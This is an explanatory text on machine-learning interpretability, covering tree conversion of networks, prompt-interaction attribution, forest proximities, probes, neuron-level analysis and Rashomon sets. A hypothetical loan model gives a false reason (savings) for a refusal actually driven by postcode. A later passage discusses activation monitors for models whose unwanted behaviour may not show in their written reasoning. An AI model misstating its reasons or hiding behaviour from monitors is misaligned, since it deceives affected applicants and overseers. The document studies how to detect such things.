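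With several features, each question involves a weighted sum. A unit with weights 0.8 and −0.5 and constant 0.1 becomes the question "is 0.8·x1 − 0.5·x2 + 0.1 greater than 0?" In later layers, the weights in the question depend on which earlier units are on, so the same unit becomes a different question in different branches of the tree.

Each additional unit can double the number of on-or-off patterns, so 20 units allow up to 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 patterns. Many of these may be impossible. In the ramp, for example, the second unit can't be on while the first is off. If all 20 units are in one layer and there are two features, the units' boundaries are 20 straight lines, which divide the plane into at most 211 regions. With ten features, the limit rises to 616,666.

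*Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees* (Monke, Fresz and colleagues, 2025) presents RENTT, an algorithm that reduces the size of the tree by building only the branches that the available data use. It runs every case through the network, records which units are on, and creates a path for each pattern that occurs. The trees had the same error or accuracy as the networks on every data set tested. The table shows the sizes of some of the trees.

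| Task | Hidden units | Nodes in the tree |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute value of one number | 12 | 39 |
| Weighted sum of three features | 12 | 48 |
| Wine quality | 12 | 68 |
| California house prices | 12 | 159 |
| Car evaluation | 12 | 398 |
| Type of forest cover | 96 | 7,638,684 |

RENTT is much faster than an earlier exact algorithm, whose running time grew with roughly the 19th power of the number of hidden units, so doubling the units multiplied the time by about 500,000. RENTT's running time grew with a power of 1.3 to 1.5, so doubling the units at most about triples the time. Monke and colleagues extrapolate that converting a network with 10,000 hidden units would take 3 to 30 minutes and require 31 to 630 gigabytes of memory.

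The tree is exact only for patterns that occurred in the data. If a new applicant produces a different pattern, the tree has no path for them. The algorithm can add one, but only by going back to the original network. A missing path is obvious, so this failure is safer than an ordinary surrogate's wrong prediction, which is hard to tell from a correct one. Building every possible path would remove the problem, but would take far more time and memory.

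Monke and colleagues have implemented the method only for fully connected networks, though their theory also covers networks for images and sequences. Hidden units with smooth activation functions, such as sigmoids, require an approximation.

### Whether an enormous exact tree is interpretable

An exact tree with millions of nodes is hardly more interpretable than the network it came from. The tree for forest cover has about 13 nodes for each of the 581,012 cases in the data. A complete path through it has 96 tests, each on a weighted sum of 54 features, and ends in a formula for each of seven classes. Following a single path, as a reader would with an ordinary tree, therefore takes about 5,600 multiplications, almost as many as the roughly 5,700 needed to run the original network.

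In Lipton's terms, the tree isn't simulatable, since nobody could work through it in a reasonable time. It isn't decomposable either, because a weighted sum of elevation, shade and dozens of soil types has no plain meaning. Monke and colleagues agree that their trees are too complex to understand directly. Rudin argued that a perfect explanation would make the black box unnecessary, but this perfect copy is no easier to read than the original.

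Even the small trees can obscure a simple function. A tree needs only one question and two leaves to compute the absolute value of a number, but the tree converted from a network has 39 nodes. A weighted sum needs no questions, yet its converted tree has 48 nodes. The extra nodes correspond to units switching on and off in ways that barely affect the output. This detail is useful to an engineer who suspects that a network is larger than necessary, but a graph would be more useful to someone who only wants to know what the network computes.

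The formulas in the leaves are more useful than the tree as a whole. Monke and colleagues use them to report each feature's effect (its weight in the formula that applies to the case) and its contribution (the weight times the feature's value). For the 12-unit networks, calculating contributions took 0.02 to 0.04 seconds, compared with 13 to 28 seconds for LIME and 74 to 198 seconds for estimated Shapley attributions. However, an analyst can get the weights without a tree, because they are the gradient of the weighted sum that the network computes before any final sigmoid, and ordinary network software can calculate that gradient for any case.

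Monke and colleagues call these contributions the "ground truth" and report that other methods diverge from them by more than 150% in nearly every comparison. Much of the divergence arises because the methods measure different things. If a feature has a weight of 4 and a value of 0.5, its contribution is 2. If 0.5 is also the feature's average value, its interventional Shapley attribution is 0, because that measures the difference from an average case. Both numbers are correct. Even for the network that had learned a simple weighted sum almost perfectly, Monke and colleagues found a 383% difference between the two methods, which they attribute mainly to the different starting points.

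Monke and colleagues also ran the standard methods on both the networks and the converted trees. On the iris data, the two sets of results differed by more than 200%. They see this as a defect in the methods, but LIME and Shapley estimators use only inputs and outputs, so they should give the same results for identical functions, apart from random sampling. The results more likely differ because these methods test altered cases, and the tree is guaranteed to match the network only on patterns found in the data.

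### Boosted trees fitted to a language model

Trees can also be useful when nobody intends to read them. An analyst can fit trees to a large language model's behaviour on a single prompt, then use them for calculations that would take too many runs of the model itself. The trees cover only one prompt because a model with billions of weights is too large to convert into a tree.

The calculations concern interactions, where the effect of several words together differs from the sum of their separate effects. Suppose a model scores how positive a review is. The score is 0 with both "not" and "good" masked, 2 with only "good" visible, −0.5 with only "not" visible, and −2 with both visible. The separate effects add up to 1.5, so the interaction is −2 − 1.5 = −3.5, which a list of single-word attributions would not show.

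A prompt with 256 words has 32,640 pairs and about 2.8 million triples, so measuring each interaction separately is impractical. Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *ProxySPEX*, propose a shortcut:

1. Mask random parts of the prompt, such as words or sentences, and record the model's output. Repeat this several thousand times.
2. Train boosted trees to predict the output from which parts were visible.
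3. Read the interactions from the trees, and keep the largest. About 200 were enough in their tests.
4. Refit the sizes of those interactions to the recorded outputs if this improves the predictions.

The output has to be a number. For a classifier of movie reviews, Butler and colleagues use the model's score for the "positive" class. For a model that writes text, they use the probability it assigns to its original answer after the masking. A vendor that returns only text may not provide this probability.

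The shortcut relies on large interactions usually containing smaller ones. If three words matter together, some pairs of them probably matter too. Butler and colleagues checked this on 20 movie reviews and 20 captioned images. They listed the strongest interactions and looked at the combinations made by leaving one part out of each. On average, over 80% of those combinations were also on the list. Trees suit this pattern because they add features one split at a time. When an interaction among five parts came without any smaller ones, boosted trees did much worse.

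Random forests were also worse than boosted trees at imitating the models. A forest averages trees that are each trained to fit the whole output, while boosting can use separate trees for separate groups of words. The method comes from research on tree ensembles, but the original random forest is not the best ensemble for it.

Butler and colleagues tested ProxySPEX on movie reviews, captioned images and two question-answering tasks, using Llama models for the question answering. Its fidelity was about 15% to 25% higher than that of a linear model, which can't represent interactions. It matched the fidelity of SPEX, an earlier method for finding interactions, with about a tenth as many runs of the model being explained. At the highest setting they tested, explaining one prediction for a 256-word review still takes 16,384 runs.

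They call their measure "faithfulness", but it compares only outputs, so it is a form of fidelity. It also gives equal weight to every possible way of masking the prompt. For a 256-word prompt, nearly all of these maskings leave between 104 and 152 words visible, so the score mostly reflects how well the trees predict the model's response to text with about half the words masked.

In another test, which is closer to what a user wants to know, ProxySPEX used the trees to choose which parts of the full prompt to remove. Removing those parts changed the model's actual output more than removing the parts chosen by the linear model. This is better evidence than fidelity alone because if the trees had chosen the wrong parts, removing them would have had only a small effect.

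The same procedure works on a model's internal components. Butler and colleagues switched off random combinations of the 96 attention heads in three layers of a Llama model. Attention heads are the components that pass information between words. The researchers fitted trees to the model's accuracy on history questions under 5,000 of these combinations, which took about two and a half hours on one graphics processor. When they used the trees to decide which heads to keep, the reduced model answered more new questions correctly than one reduced using a linear model.

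### Estimating what the trees miss

ProxySPEX reports the interactions in its trees, which may differ from those in the language model. Extracting them can also be slow, because the number of terms may grow fourfold with each tree level, to about a million per tree at ten levels. *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (Thies, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) addresses both problems with a method called ProxySHAP.

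Like TreeSHAP, ProxySHAP works through the trees one leaf at a time. A case reaches a leaf only if certain words are visible and certain others are masked. For a pair of words that both appear on the path, the leaf adds

leaf value × (−1)ᵘ / [(a + b + 1) × C(a + b, a)]

to the pair's Shapley interaction. Here u is how many of the two words must be masked, a is how many other words must be visible, b is how many others must be masked, and C(a + b, a) is the number of ways to choose a items from a + b.

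In the "not good" example, a tree with one leaf for each combination has values of −2 for both words, 2 for "good" alone, −0.5 for "not" alone and 0 for neither. The signs reverse for the leaves with only one of the words, so the total is −2 − 2 + 0.5 + 0 = −3.5, as before. If the leaf for both words also required a third word to be visible, it would add only half as much. Pairs that never share a path have no interaction in the trees, so the algorithm can skip them. The running time for each interaction grows in proportion to the size of the trees.

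To correct for what the trees miss, Thies and colleagues use the fact that interactions are additive:

interaction in the model = interaction in the trees + interaction in the difference between them.

The trees give the first term exactly. The differences between the model's outputs and the trees' predictions on the prompts already sampled give an estimate of the second. If the sample included every possible masking, the result would be exact even if the trees predicted the model's outputs poorly.

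With fewer queries, the correction can make the answer worse, because the estimate of the second term is noisy. For n features and interactions of up to k features, where k is at least 2, the variance can grow in proportion to nᵏ⁻¹ divided by the number of queries. With 20 features and interactions of up to three, nᵏ⁻¹ is 400, so a few thousand queries may be enough. With 256 words, it is 65,536, and the correction would need far more queries than that. Thies and colleagues recommend the correction for problems with fewer than 30 features, or when the number of queries far exceeds nᵏ⁻¹. In their tests on medium-sized problems, the second condition required more than 10,000 queries. The correction reliably helped for attributions to single features.

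In a comparison with earlier methods on 54 data sets of tables, images, text, graphs and image–text pairs, ProxySHAP had the lowest error with both small and large numbers of queries, often by several orders of magnitude. The error measure was the sum of squared errors divided by the sum of squared true values. A version that used a linear model with interaction terms instead of trees was competitive and sometimes better, but became impractical with many features.

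Measuring these errors requires knowing the true interactions. For many of the larger tables, the model under study was a tree ensemble, which made exact calculation possible but may have favoured a method that fits trees. Thies and colleagues acknowledge this and report that the advantage persists for networks and other models. For language models, however, they calculated true values by trying every masking, which was possible only for inputs of at most 25 parts. The evidence is therefore strong for short texts but weaker for long prompts.

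Another test used a model that matches images with captions. Its inputs had about 60 to 72 parts, and the true interactions were unknown. Without the correction, ProxySHAP was better than the alternatives at identifying parts whose removal changed the model's output. The correction made ProxySHAP about ten times slower and did not improve its results.

### What the trees establish about the language model

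If the fidelity is high, the trees summarize well how the model's output for one prompt changes when parts of that prompt are masked. They don't describe the model's internal computation, and their splits need not match any steps in it. A different prompt requires new queries and new trees. Butler and colleagues warn that if the trees imitate the model badly, the interactions may not represent its reasoning.

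This limited information can still expose a false reason. In the earlier example, a language model refuses an applicant because of her postcode but gives her savings as the reason. Suppose the application also names her neighbourhood, and the model refuses her if either the postcode or the neighbourhood is unmasked. Masking only one of them doesn't change the decision, so a test of one part at a time would miss both. If 1 stands for a refusal and 0 for an acceptance, the interaction between the two is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1, which ProxySPEX or ProxySHAP could detect. If masking her savings never changes the decision, the stated reason is wrong.

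The bank should still check the finding without masks, because the model might count a missing address against her. It could replace her address with a real one from another area and see whether the model still refuses her.

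## Similar cases and learned features

Trees fitted to a language model can show which parts of a prompt change its answer. A refused loan applicant may also want to know which past borrowers the model treats as similar to her, and an engineer may want to know what the model computes between input and output. Random forests provide a good way to find similar borrowers, and neural networks provide a rougher one. The engineer's question hardly arises for a forest, which splits on columns that already have names, but it is important for a network because a network builds its own features.

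### Proximity in a forest

The proximity of two cases is the share of a forest's trees in which they end in the same leaf. For example, a forest of five trees might sort two applicants like this:

| | Tree 1 | Tree 2 | Tree 3 | Tree 4 | Tree 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First applicant | leaf 3 | leaf 1 | leaf 4 | leaf 2 | leaf 6 |
| Second applicant | leaf 3 | leaf 2 | leaf 4 | leaf 2 | leaf 1 |

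They share a leaf in trees 1, 3 and 4, so their proximity is 3/5 = 0.6.

Proximity depends only on the features that the trees use. Two applicants who live far apart can have a proximity of 1 if no tree splits on location. Two applicants whose savings differ by $100 can have a low proximity if many of the trees' cut-offs fall between the two amounts.

Analysts use proximities to find prototypes and outliers. A prototype is a typical case of a class, whose nearest neighbours by proximity mostly belong to that class. An outlier has low proximity to the rest of its class. *Geometry- and Accuracy-Preserving Random Forest Proximities* (Rhodes, Cutler and Moon, 2022) lists the seven most outlying images in a set of handwritten digits, some of which might be hard even for a person to read. Proximities can also fill in missing values. If an applicant's savings are unknown, and she has a proximity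 of 0.6 to a borrower with $5,000 and 0.4 to one with $8,000, the estimate is 0.6 × 5,000 + 0.4 × 8,000 = $6,200.

To look for clusters, analysts usually draw a map that places cases with high proximity close together. Hastie, Tibshirani and Friedman (2009), in *The Elements of Statistical Learning*, doubt that these maps are useful, because the maps often look much the same whatever the data and tend to form a star with one arm per class. A tree stops splitting once a group is pure, so cases deep inside a single-class region often share a leaf and end up at the tip of an arm. Cases near the boundary between classes lie near the centre. The arms are clearer when the forest classifies well, so an analyst who sees a clear star may learn little beyond the forest's error rate.

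The map can make the forest look more accurate than it is. Suppose two borrowers have almost identical features but different outcomes. Each tree grows until every leaf contains only one outcome, so any tree trained on both borrowers must put them in different leaves. About 40% of trees are trained on both, so the borrowers' proximity can't be much above 0.6, however alike they are. On a data set of sonar signals, Rhodes and colleagues found that the usual proximities separated the two classes almost perfectly, although the forest's out-of-bag error was about 16%.

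### Proximities that reproduce the forest's predictions

Rhodes and colleagues propose a different measure, RF-GAP, that avoids this problem. To find borrower j's weight in the prediction for borrower i, it uses only the trees that left i out of their training samples. In each of these trees, j gets a weight of zero if the two are in different leaves. If they share a leaf, the weight is one divided by the number of training cases in it. RF-GAP then averages the weights over the trees. (A borrower who appears twice in a bootstrap sample counts twice.)

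For example, suppose two trees left i out. Her leaf holds four training cases in the first tree and two in the second. A borrower in both leaves gets a weight of (1/4 + 1/2)/2 = 0.375. If that borrower repaid and all the others in the two leaves defaulted, the trees predict 0.25 and 0.5, which also average to 0.375.

Rhodes and colleagues prove that when the target is a number, the average outcome weighted by RF-GAP equals the forest's out-of-bag prediction. For categories, a vote weighted by RF-GAP matches the out-of-bag prediction if every leaf is pure. In a diabetes data set, the forest's out-of-bag error was 24.3%. The error of a vote weighted by RF-GAP was within 0.2 percentage points of this, while the error of a vote weighted by the original proximities differed by 14.8 points. RF-GAP also filled in missing values more accurately than three other definitions on every data set tested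 when at most half the values were missing.

A lender can therefore list the past borrowers behind a forest's prediction, with weights that fully account for it. For a new applicant, the lender uses every tree, since no tree's training sample included her.

The method needs out-of-bag cases as well as leaves. *The Generalized Proximity Forest* (2025) extends it to forests that classify time series, which required adding bootstrap sampling because the original version of those forests had no out-of-bag cases.

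### Distances inside a network

An analyst can describe each case in a random forest with a list that has one entry per leaf, set to 1 if the case reaches that leaf and 0 otherwise. The proximity of two cases is the number of entries that are 1 for both, divided by the number of trees. A neural network also turns each case into a list of numbers, the activations of the units in a layer. This list is the network's representation of the case at that layer, and an analyst can measure the distance between two representations.

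A proximity of 0.6 has a fixed meaning, whereas the meaning of a distance of 0.6 depends on the layer and on the scale of each unit. Suppose an applicant has activations (0, 0) in a layer of two ReLU units, one borrower has (1, 0) and another has (0, 2). The first borrower is closer to the applicant. Dividing the second unit's incoming weights and constant by 10 and multiplying its outgoing weights by 10 leaves the network's predictions unchanged, but the second borrower moves to (0, 0.2) and becomes the closer one.

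Forests and networks can also give completely different measures of similarity between cases, even when their predictions are about the same. In the twin-feature example, suppose one applicant has a high income and low savings, and another has the reverse. Both models predict about 0.5 for each applicant. Every tree in the forest splits on one of the two features, so it sends the applicants to different leaves, and their proximity is 0. The linear unit with weights of 0.5 and 0.5 outputs 0.5 for both, so the distance between them is 0.

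Whether distance between representations explains a prediction depends on the network. Biloš, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models*, tested this on three tabular foundation models, which take labelled rows as input. They froze each model's internal representations and tried to recover its predictions with simple rules. One rule takes a vote among the five labelled rows with the nearest representations. Another picks the class whose average representation is nearest. A third takes a vote weighted by the model's attention weights, which control how much information each row takes from the others. The table shows average accuracy on 49 data sets.

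| | TabPFNv2 | TabICLv2 | Mitra |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | 0.854 | 0.864 | 0.860 |
| Five nearest rows | 0.547 | 0.856 | 0.789 |
| Nearest class average | 0.523 | 0.854 | 0.769 |
| Attention-weighted vote | 0.804 | 0.470 | 0.815 |

The three models are about equally accurate, but distance works well for finding similar cases only in TabICLv2. In TabPFNv2, a vote among the nearest rows in the final layer matches the model's prediction on only about half of the test cases. A lender who used those rows to explain a refusal would often list borrowers who had little influence on the prediction.

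The attention weights in one late layer of TabPFNv2 are a better guide. When Biloš and colleagues made them all equal, accuracy fell from 0.87 to 0.49, no better than always predicting the most common class. So the model depends on these weights. But the vote doesn't capture everything the model does, and it matches the model less closely as the number of classes grows beyond two. RF-GAP is proven to match a forest, but an analyst has to find and test a suitable rule for each kind of network.

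### Tracing a prediction to training cases

Some methods for tracing predictions to training cases have moved in the opposite direction, from networks to trees. Yeh and colleagues introduced representer points for networks in 2018. The method looks at the last layer, where the output is a weighted sum of activations. Suppose the weights w minimise

(1/n) × Σ L(yᵢ, w·fᵢ) + λ‖w‖²,

where fᵢ is the list of activations for training case i, L is the loss, and the last term penalises large weights. At the minimum the gradient is zero, which gives

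w = Σ αᵢfᵢ, with αᵢ = −L′ᵢ/(2λn).

Here L′ᵢ is the rate at which the loss on case i changes as the output for that case rises. The output for a new case t is therefore Σ αᵢ(fᵢ·fₜ), so each training case contributes its weight, αᵢ, times its similarity to the new case, fᵢ·fₜ.

For example, suppose the last layer receives one activation, the loss is squared error, and λ is 0.375. One borrower repaid (y = 1) and has an activation of 1, and another defaulted (y = 0) and has an activation of 0.5. The best weight is 0.5, and the values of α are 2/3 and −1/3. For an applicant with an activation of 1, the first borrower contributes 2/3 and the second −1/3 × 0.5 = −1/6. These add up to 0.5, the network's output. Ordinary training may stop before it reaches a minimum, and then the analyst has to retrain the last layer first.

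A tree ensemble has no last layer of this kind, so *TREX* applies the formula to a surrogate, with a similarity based on the trees in place of fᵢ·fₜ. Brophy and Lowd used it on a census data set to trace a wrong prediction about a 17-year-old's income to a cluster of very similar training cases that contributed heavily. The contributions add up to the surrogate's output, not the ensemble's. RF-GAP avoids this problem for random forests, but it doesn't apply directly to boosted trees, whose predictions aren't averages of past outcomes.

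Unlike either method, influence estimates address what the model would have predicted if a training case had been missing. One of the lender's five past borrowers with low savings repaid, so a tree that splits only on savings predicts 0.2 for a new applicant with low savings. Without that borrower it would predict 0, and without one of the four who defaulted it would predict 0.25. The influence of the borrower who repaid is therefore 0.2, and each defaulter's is −0.05.

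Retraining a large network without each case in turn would take too long, so influence estimates for networks use gradients to approximate how removing a case would change the weights. This doesn't work directly for trees, because removing a case can change a split abruptly. But if the splits are held fixed, an analyst can calculate how each training case affects the values in the leaves. *Adapting and Evaluating Influence-Estimation Methods for Gradient-Boosted Decision Trees* (2022) tests adapted estimates on four boosted-tree programs.

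Holding the splits fixed can hide part of a case's influence. In the lender's larger tree, which also splits on debts, the one borrower with low savings who repaid is alone in a leaf that predicts 1. If the splits stay fixed, removing this borrower leaves the leaf empty. A tree retrained without this borrower wouldn't make that split and would predict 0 for everyone with low savings.

### Named columns and learned features

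Similar cases and influential cases still don't show what a model computed. For tabular data, a feature ranking often gives a fair idea, because a banker, for example, knows what "savings" means and can guess why it matters. A ranking of pixels is less helpful because a single pixel has no such meaning.

For example, suppose two networks each take two neighbouring pixels as input, and each pixel is independently black or white with equal probability. One network detects uniform patches by outputting 1 if the pixels match. The other detects edges by outputting 1 if they differ. Each performs its own task without error. Shuffling either pixel raises the squared error by 0.5 in both networks, so permutation importance can't distinguish the edge detector from the uniform-patch detector.

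Larger networks combine such results over many layers. Later units in an image network can respond to wheels or faces, though no column in the data records either, so researchers try to find out what the units in the middle represent. This work has no direct counterpart for forests, because every split tests an original column and no split uses the result of another tree. Even in boosting, the finished trees all use the original columns. A path through a tree does combine conditions, such as low savings and high debts, but those conditions are already expressed in named columns.

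An analyst could treat the list of leaves that a case reaches as a representation and look for concepts in it, but the forest uses that list only to look up and combine the leaves' predictions. A forest trained on pixels has the same structure, so its splits are easy to read but mean little.

Tabular foundation models fall between the two because they receive named columns and then build features from them. TabPFNv2 keeps a separate list of activations for each cell of the table, so a column such as income has its own activations in every layer. TabPFN-3 combines each row into a single list before it compares rows, as *When Does Depth Help?* (2026) describes. After that step, no part of the list belongs to income alone.

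### Probes

A probe is a simple function, usually linear, that an analyst trains to predict a property of a case from a network's activations. If it succeeds on new cases, the activations contain information about the property. For example, an analyst could test whether an image network represents wheels by training a probe on its activations for images that people have labelled as containing wheels or not.

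Gupta, Sethi and Kumar (2026), in *TabPFN Through The Looking Glass*, looked for the intermediate steps of a calculation in TabPFN v2. They gave the model data in which the outcome was z = a·b + c, then trained a linear probe to read the product a·b from the activations. The product was easy to recover in the middle layers and harder to recover in later ones. They take this as evidence that the model multiplies before it adds.

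The evidence is weaker than it seems, because a·b equals z − c. A linear probe can subtract, so it can recover the product from any layer that contains both the answer and c. In the same study, a probe could already read the answer well at layer 5, one layer before the product became much easier to read. The model may compute the product as a separate step, but the probe would succeed even if the model didn't.

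Another experiment shows that a probe's success can depend on the set-up. Gupta and colleagues generated many data sets with different coefficients and ran the model separately on each. A single probe could not read the coefficients across these runs. When they combined the data sets into one and added a column indicating which coefficients applied, the probe succeeded. They suspect that the probe learned to recognise the data sets instead of decoding the coefficients.

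Information can also be present in a form that the network can't use. When Biloš and colleagues removed part of TabPFNv2's first block of layers, a probe trained on a later layer of the intact model lost 37.6 percentage points of accuracy. A new probe, trained after the removal, still recovered the classes better than chance. The damaged model therefore retained some of the information, but not in the form that its later layers were trained to use.

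Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) warn in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that probes can produce plausible results even for networks with random weights. An analyst should therefore at least run the same probe on an untrained network.

### Neurons and sparse autoencoders

A probe finds only what the analyst decides to look for. An analyst can instead start with the network's hidden units, or neurons, and find out what each one does. The analyst collects the inputs that activate a neuron most strongly, proposes a description, and checks whether the description predicts the neuron's response to new inputs.

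In 2023 many researchers considered this approach unpromising. Anthropic (2023) argued that the neuron is not a natural unit for human understanding, because many neurons respond to seemingly unrelated inputs. One neuron in an image network responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

The usual explanation was superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons. For example, two neurons whose outputs can be positive or negative could represent three concepts as (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). A later ReLU unit whose only input is the first neuron outputs 1 for the first concept and 0 for the other two, because it replaces negative inputs with zero. Similar units can pick out the other concepts if only one is present at a time. But an analyst who looked only at the first neuron would see it respond to all three.

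A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to separate such mixtures. It takes a layer's activations h and computes a much longer list of features, z = max(0, Wh + b). It then reconstructs the activations as ĥ = Dz + c. Training minimises

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ × Σ zⱼ.

The first term rewards an accurate reconstruction, and the second keeps most features at zero. In the example, an autoencoder with three features could assign one to each concept. An analyst then describes each feature by examining the inputs that activate it. However, these are features of the autoencoder, and its reconstruction may leave out something the original network uses.

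By 2026 several studies had suggested that neurons were easier to understand than researchers had thought. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that describing what a language model computes takes no more neurons than autoencoder features. In October, Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that most neurons can be studied directly. Each neuron has two poles, one for positive and one for negative activations. Cammarata estimates that about 90% of the poles in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, another 7% or so have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood.

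On this account, many apparent mixtures are extensions of one idea. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata cautions that the 90% figure comes from preliminary audits and depends on what counts as one job and how weak an activation can be and still be included.

A companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), gives more direct tests. The researchers switched off the weakest 92.2% of the neuron activations they studied in another Qwen model, and the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. They also wrote short descriptions of neurons and gave them to a second model, which distinguished passages that activated a neuron from random text with 95% accuracy, though this is a fairly easy test. In a harder test, they replaced a neuron's strong activations with values simulated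 from its description, which repaired 73% of the repairable damage caused by removing the neuron.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion by looking at what neurons contribute to a model's output as well as what activates them. One neuron in a Llama model responds to prompts about two seemingly unrelated topics, password cracking and the Gospels. In both cases it makes the word "John" more likely, as in the program John the Ripper or the author of the fourth Gospel. Shone and Dunlap, working with Anthropic, found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. This figure doesn't show how often a neuron contributes different concepts on different occasions. They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, though most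 of these represent something related to the fact.

Even if people understood each neuron, they would still have a very large number of them to follow. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need for each token (a word or part of a word) if their loss may rise by no more than 2.9%. Among the Gemma 3 models, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. If Cammarata is right, a large network is much like a random forest, in that people can read its parts one at a time but nobody can work through them all.

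A complete account may not be necessary for every purpose. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026), Lindsey wrote that Anthropic's interpretability team had moved away from its long-term aim of fully understanding networks by breaking them into parts. The team now prioritises research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so people who read only the text may miss signs of unwanted behaviour. The team wants to develop monitors that inspect activations directly.

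Such a monitor needs a reliable signal of a particular behaviour more than a description of every neuron. In a companion post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap selected neurons to detect harmful text without further training. The neurons generally did better than searches for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Someone with such examples may therefore get a better monitor by training a classifier, even if it reveals little about how the rest of the network works.

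## Many equally good models and conflicting explanations

In 2001 Breiman observed that many different models often fit the same data about equally well, and that each suggests a different account of which features matter. He called this the Rashomon effect, after Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film in which four witnesses describe one event differently. For example, a bank that trains the same network twice may get two equally accurate models that refuse the same applicant for different reasons.

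Explanations can also conflict when there is only one model. The three common causes need different remedies:

- One method explains different models. The analyst should explain the model in use, or report how much the explanation varies among good models.
- Different methods explain the same model. The analyst should decide what to ask and use the method that answers it.
- One method explains the same model twice but makes different random choices. The analyst should draw more samples or use an exact algorithm.

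Retraining a network with a new random seed produces a different model, so more sampling by the explanation method won't remove the resulting conflict.

### The Rashomon set

The Rashomon set contains all models in a class whose error is within a chosen margin of the best. Fisher and colleagues measure the margin ε from a reference model, which may be the best model that anyone has found or one that an organisation already uses:

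R(ε) = all f in the class with expected loss(f) ≤ expected loss(reference) + ε.

For example, if the reference tree misclassifies 20% of applicants and ε is 0.01, the set contains every tree in the class that misclassifies at most 21%. Models A, B and C from the twin-feature example all have zero error, so they belong to the set even when ε is 0.

### The range of a feature's importance

Fisher and colleagues define model class reliance as a feature's lowest and highest importance across the models in the Rashomon set. For the twin features, one model class consists of the models that predict w·x1 + (1 − w)·x2, with w between 0 and 1.

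These models all predict y without error, because x1 and x2 both equal y in the data. As with the linear unit, the permutation importance of income (x1) is w²/2, where w is its weight.

The importance of income ranges from 0 in model B (w = 0) to 0.5 in model A (w = 1), with no loss of accuracy. The importance of savings is (1 − w)²/2, which has the same range.

The two ranges are misleading when read separately. Each feature can have an importance of 0, but no model in the class gives both features 0, because their importances always add up to at least 0.25. Shuffling the two columns together raises the error by 0.5 for every value of w. The lender can conclude that every good model in this class needs at least one of the two features, but not which one it uses.

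The range also depends on the model class. If w could be any number, the range would have no upper limit. For example, the model 2·x1 − x2 would also fit the data perfectly, and income's importance in it would be 2.

### What COMPAS might rely on

Because COMPAS is secret, nobody outside the company can shuffle its inputs. Fisher and colleagues instead used public records of 3,373 defendants in Broward County, Florida, to study models that predict each defendant's COMPAS score for violent reoffending, not whether the defendant reoffended.

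They used 500 defendants to train a reference model and to define a flexible class of models, which predict a score from a defendant's similarity to those 500. They then used the other 2,873 defendants to compute the range of reliance across models in this class whose loss was at most about 10% above the reference model's. The table gives reliance as a ratio, where 1 means no reliance.

| | Race and sex | Age, prior offences and felony charge |
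|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 1.09 | 2.78 |
| Range over good models | 1.00 to 1.56 | 1.77 to 3.61 |
| 95% confidence interval for the range | 1.00 to 1.73 | 1.62 to 3.96 |

Shuffling race and sex would raise the loss of any good model in the class by at most 56%, while shuffling the other three features would raise it by at least 77%. Fisher and colleagues conclude that race and sex play at most a modest role in COMPAS, possibly none, and matter less than the other features. Examining only the reference model could not establish an upper limit, since another good model might rely on race much more.

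The conclusion assumes that at least one good model in the class relies on race and sex as much as COMPAS does, either directly or through features missing from the records. We cannot confirm this from the data. The two confidence intervals also overlap slightly. Finally, 3.61 is the highest reliance of any model in the class, good or bad, so COMPAS may depend on age and criminal history more than the range suggests.

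### Listing trees and sampling networks

Fisher and colleagues could compute this range because finding the extremes for their model class reduces to a well-studied optimisation problem. They describe the same computation for neural networks as an open problem. For small trees, a more direct approach is to list the good ones.

*SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees* (Arslan, van der Linden and colleagues, 2025) presents an algorithm that lists trees from best to worst. It scores each tree by its share of errors plus a penalty for each leaf. A tree's score is the sum of the scores of the two branches below its first split, so the algorithm can keep a sorted list for each branch and combine them. If the two best left branches score 0.10 and 0.40 and the two best right branches score 0.10 and 0.32, the best tree scores 0.20. The next candidates score 0.10 + 0.32 = 0.42 and 0.40 + 0.10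 = 0.50. The algorithm does not have to build worse combinations unless someone asks for them.

The full list of trees can be enormous. With ten yes-or-no features and four levels, there are 10 × 9² × 8⁴ × 7⁸, or about 19 trillion, ways to fill a complete tree without repeating a feature on any path. Arslan and colleagues note that the Rashomon set alone may exceed a trillion trees. An analyst who stops their algorithm early still has the best trees. In their tests, the algorithm produced most sets of up to a million trees in under 10 seconds, but it accepts only yes-or-no features and becomes impractical for deep trees.

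They also tested how many trees an analyst needs for a stable importance ranking. They measured a feature's importance by how much the best scores worsen without it, and compared the rankings from the single best tree and the best 100 trees with the ranking from the best 10,000.

| Agreement with the best 10,000 trees | Best tree | Best 100 trees |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly the same top five features | 19 of 29 data sets | 26 of 29 |
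| Similar ranking of all features | 5 of 29 | 17 of 29 |

"Similar" here means a Kendall correlation of at least 0.7, which means at least about 85% of feature pairs are in the same order. One tree is therefore often enough to find the leading features but rarely enough to rank them all. However, this measure can be stable even when individual trees use different features. For example, it gives both twin features an importance of 0, as does dropping one and retraining.

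Nobody can list all good neural networks in this way. Their weights are continuous, so there are infinitely many networks. Changing a weight in an early layer also changes the inputs to every later layer, so the score doesn't split into independent parts that an algorithm could sort and combine. Researchers instead train many networks and keep the good ones. Such a sample can show that explanations vary, but it may miss good networks that training rarely reaches, so the true range of importance may be wider.

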